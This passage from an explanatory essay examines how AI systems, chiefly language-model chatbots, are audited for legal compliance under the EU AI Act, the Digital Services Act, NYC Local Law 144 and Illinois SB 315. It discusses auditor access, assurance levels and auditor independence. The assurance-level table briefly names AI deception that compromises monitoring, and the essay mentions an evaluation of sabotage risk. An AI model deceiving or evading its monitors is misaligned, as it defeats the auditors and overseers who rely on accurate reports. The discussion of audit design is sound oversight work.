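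That last requirement matters because a continuous result depends on how accurate its judge is. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents a system that continuously scores answers against criteria from EU law and other rules, and can exclude a model whose score falls too low. On 49 test cases, its four small judge models agreed with the annotated verdicts 51.5 to 69.1 per cent of the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered one judge's agreement by up to 25 points. With judges this weak, a company could withdraw a good model or keep a bad one.

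ETSI illustrates its procedure with an invented assistant that summarises support tickets and drafts replies. No personal data may appear in its outputs or logs. A program scans for names, email addresses and phone numbers every week and after each deployment, and the company keeps the evidence for 180 days. The threshold is 0.5 per cent, because false alarms make zero impractical. In the sample report, the scanner finds personal data in 0.3 per cent of cases, so the system counts as "conformant".

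The GDPR has no such allowance. The assistant may be fine if the 0.3 per cent are all false alarms, but each real disclosure to the wrong person could be a breach. The scanner can't distinguish the two, and would count even a reply that properly greets a customer by name. A person should therefore read every detection, even when the total is below the threshold.

The specification is voluntary, and ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not mandate its approach. The specification allows self-assessment, in which the company that provides the system sets the thresholds, runs the measurements, reviews the report and records its own conformity status. It also allows an outside auditor or certification body to assess the same evidence.

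## Independent audits and what the law requires of them

An outside auditor can keep a brokerage firm from choosing the questions, judge and thresholds used to test its own system. To do so, the auditor needs independence from the firm, enough access to the system, an agreed standard to test against, and a duty to report the findings to someone besides the firm's management.

Outside testing of the leading AI developers has often fallen short on all of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, participation was voluntary, and confidential contracts set the terms. Developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of a test, and some evaluators depended on them for funding.

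### What an auditor can see at each level of access

| Access | A violation it could reveal | A violation it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The answer about the bond fund leaves out the loss in 2022 | Last month the chatbot gave a customer's balance to her former husband |
| Logs of real conversations | The disclosure of the balance, with the date and the account | Unlawful answers to questions that no customer has asked yet |
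| Instructions and source documents | An instruction tells the chatbot to mention risks only if the customer asks | The chatbot ignores an instruction that is correct |
| The model itself, without the firm's filters | The model recommends specific shares whenever the filter fails | The firm's database still holds last year's rate sheet |

An auditor with access only to the public interface can prove that the chatbot omits a warning, but needs the logs to find out how many customers received that answer. That number matters under FINRA's rule on prior approval.

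The deployer usually supplies the logs, so the auditor should check that they are complete. The auditor can do this by holding a few conversations from ordinary accounts and checking whether they appear in the logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing log entries at random, and counting it against a company if it refuses access without good reason.

The auditor must also establish that the system under test is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the second, auditors compare a statistical signature of the audited model with that of the deployed one. This would show whether the model had been replaced, but it probably wouldn't detect a change of rate sheet.

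An auditor with deep access could leak trade secrets or customers' data. Companies negotiating a merger manage this risk with clean rooms, closed environments where a few people can read confidential files but not take them away. An AI company could let auditors work the same way.

### Layered audits of developer, model and application

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposed an early and influential design that divides the work into three audits, each with its own subject and access.

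| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, responsibilities and quality management | Staff, premises, internal documents and training methods |
| Model | Performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, before anyone builds a product on the model | The model and its training data |
| Application | Whether a product's purpose is lawful, and how its outputs affect people over time | Inputs and outputs, and public information about the product |

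The results of each audit inform the others. If a model audit found that a model was weak at arithmetic, the auditor of a savings chatbot built on it would check whether the bank had allowed for this. The developer would in turn use the chatbot's logs to identify what to repair.

An output audit belongs mostly to the application layer. Mökander and colleagues sensibly put legal compliance there because unjust discrimination, for example, depends on context and varies between jurisdictions. Testing the model alone can find the causes of a violation, such as skewed training data, but it can't show that a particular bank treated a particular customer unlawfully.

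They also argue that an auditor can test an application's legal compliance from public information, without direct access to the model. They are right that the auditor doesn't need direct access, but the auditor often needs records that only the deployer has. They recommend making governance and model audits compulsory and using application audits more selectively, which would leave many deployed chatbots without an outside check on what they write.

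### Four levels of assurance

The main current audit design, by Brundage and colleagues, focuses on the companies that develop the most capable models. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking.

| Level | Typical work | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system through its programming interface, with some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
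| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with staff interviews, partial access to the system's internals and a rerun of some company tests | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to all models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, including of the computer hardware, by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

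Only AAL-1 was achievable when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits, although the paper openly describes what the lower levels can't detect.

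The design covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence. Auditors would also check compliance with applicable regulations, but the design still focuses on serious harm. When Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with 300 recorded incidents, they left out cases without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. They would probably also have left out the wrong cancellation date that UPC gave a Hungarian subscriber, although that error broke consumer law.

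These audits also cost far more than a small deployer can afford. Even the cheapest would cost the clinic in Recklinghausen more than the maximum penalty for one repetition of its chatbot's claims. But a small output audit can still borrow the idea of listing what the auditor took on trust. Its report might state that the auditor tested the chatbot through the public website for three weeks and relied on the firm's word that its fact sheets were complete.

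### What four laws demand

The audit duties in force or on the way differ in whom they cover and in whether anyone has to look at outputs.

| Law | Who is subject to it | Who does the checking | Must anyone examine outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Yes, the provider must test the system, while an outside body works mainly from documents |
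| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | An independent auditor, every year | The law sets no specific test of generated text |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies that use automated hiring tools | An independent auditor, every year | Yes, but only for differences between groups |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most computationally demanding models | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | No stated duty, since the audit concerns the developer's compliance with its framework and reporting duties |

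#### The AI Act's new timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, and the duties had been due to start on 2 August. Many descriptions of the Act still give the original start date.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are communicating with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
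| Machine-readable marking of generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers products such as medical devices. Most of the 43 criteria in Paul and Nandy's framework test compliance with duties that are not yet binding.

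Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could matter a great deal for language models. A bank that launches a credit assistant in November 2027 may replace the assistant's documents, instructions and model within a year, and someone will have to decide which of these changes are significant.

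#### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

A conformity assessment is the formal procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The provider is responsible for it. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit assistant can be both provider and deployer.

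For most Annex III uses, including hiring and credit, the provider does the assessment itself, checking its quality management and technical documentation against the Act. An outside assessor, called a notified body, can be involved for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. The only Annex III entries in the European Union's new list of specialisms for notified bodies are biometric. The list also has a code for generative AI, but this code describes the technology a body is competent to assess and does not require providers to hire one.

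AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure for that product. The amendment makes clear that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because the product contains high-risk AI. If product law lets the manufacturer assess its own product by following harmonised standards, it can still do so, but it must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's high-risk requirements.

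The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, so someone has to examine the outputs. A notified body starts from the documentation, but may ask for more tests or run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. These requirements don't apply to a chatbot that only explains savings accounts, because that use isn't high-risk.

#### Yearly platform audits under the Digital Services Act

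Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to society.

These audits can cover language models built into a platform. The European Union's 2026 amendment calls the platform's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system. Google's AI Overviews, the subject of the Munich ruling, are part of a search engine large enough to require these audits. An auditor might sample the summaries to see whether Google's countermeasures work, but Article 37 does not require the auditor to check each summary against the pages it links to. Google could easily receive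 a favourable audit even if a summary made a false statement about a publisher.

#### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144 deals with outputs most directly. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

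The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and of combinations of these:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30 per cent) and 42 of 200 women (21 per cent), the impact ratio for women is 0.7. The law does not require the employer to address this disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, but other anti-discrimination laws may.

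For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can underestimate bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but the top 20 scorers are all men. The impact ratio is 1, even though an employer who interviews only the top 20 would interview no women.

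The rules leave a good deal to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access, or how to interpret the evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) draws on experience of such work and fills some of these gaps with criteria modelled on financial audits. These criteria add governance and risk assessment to the required statistics. Even this wider audit would not normally examine whether a rejection letter written by a language model was misleading.

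#### Frontier developers in Illinois

SB 315, the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law in July 2026. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

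A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for instance through help with a biological weapon. The audit therefore does not normally cover misleading investment advice. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The act does not expressly require the auditor to test a model, but if the developer's framework includes a commitment to testing, checking compliance may involve examining the results.

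In Cooley's (2026) view, the law moves companies from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. This improves on self-reporting, but the developer still writes much of the standard it is audited against, so an auditor can more easily find that a company broke its own framework than that the framework was too weak.

The act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. The act is less clear on whether "materials" includes the model itself. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist yet for frontier AI. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the act leaves "internal controls" largely undefined.

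Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer chooses what to redact for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can enforce the act.

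### How New York's audit law has worked

The Illinois audits and the AI Act's high-risk assessments have not begun, so New York offers the most useful evidence on compliance. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of nineteen audits linked to Local Law 144 that employers published in the first six months. That is few for a city of New York's size, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A company without a published audit may be breaking the law, exempt from it, or not using such a tool at all.

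In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. If each instance concerned a different company, the staff found potential non-compliance at 53 per cent of the companies and the department at 3 per cent. But these were potential violations, and the 32 companies may not be typical of employers in the city.

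The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A summary on the website 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reports that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

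Illinois may avoid this problem. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there. The state will also have only a few companies to watch. A law that required output audits of every bank, clinic and shop with a chatbot would face New York's difficulty on a much larger scale, and would probably need a register of deployers.

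### Who pays the auditor

All three laws that require an outside auditor let the company under audit choose and pay that auditor. Financial auditing has long worked this way, and it failed badly at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues attribute such failures partly to auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Aviation had a related problem, as the regulator had left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing.

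The Illinois General Assembly's rules forbid the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbid any payment that depends on the audit's result. This removes the most direct incentives, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Because there are so few large developers, losing one client could hurt its business.

Brundage and colleagues propose going further, with public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

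Government inspectors could do the audits instead. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that government auditing would give a single institution too much power over AI. The case for government testing of outputs is stronger than they suggest, because a financial regulator already knows its own rules and can pose as a customer without the deployer's permission, as France's AMF does in bank branches.

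### Narrow audits and broad certificates

A system can pass an audit of one property and still fail on others. New York's auditors measure selection rates and may never read what the tool writes to candidates, while those in Illinois look at catastrophic risk. Defenders of narrow tests usually argue that they are cheaper, easier to repeat and harder to dispute. An impact ratio of 0.7 is a definite result, whereas "the company manages its risks responsibly" is open to many interpretations. This defence is reasonable if the report names the property tested and nobody advertises the system as "independently audited" without saying for what.

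People tend to assume that a certificate guarantees more than the auditor intended. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap, because the public believes that an audit rules out fraud while the auditor promises much less. Mökander and colleagues write that "auditing does not equal certification", since a certificate also requires a predefined standard and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state its level of assurance and the conditions under which its findings hold, and that a certificate become invalid when those conditions change. For example, the brokerage chatbot's certificate could lapse when the firm rebuilds its document index. ETSI's specification for continuous auditing contains a similar rule.

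### The legal weight of a passed audit

Passing an audit helps a company mainly under the law that requires it. Under the AI Act, if a provider follows the official harmonised standards, its system is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. This presumption does not extend to consumer law or FINRA's rules. The Digital Services Act audit carries even less weight for an embedded AI system, because the European Union's amendment expressly preserves the AI Office's power to investigate breaches of the AI Act.

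In New York, the bias audit lets an employer use the tool for another year, but a rejected candidate can still sue for discrimination and may quote the published impact ratio. In Illinois, the audit provisions do not make a favourable report a defence. A false statement about compliance can be a violation unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

The audit laws do not change a deployer's responsibility for its chatbot's statements. If liability depends on reasonable care, an independent audit should be stronger evidence than the company's own, provided it tested the kind of answer in dispute. If a bank's chatbot misquotes a savings rate, proof that the model's developer followed its framework on biological weapons would help the bank very little.
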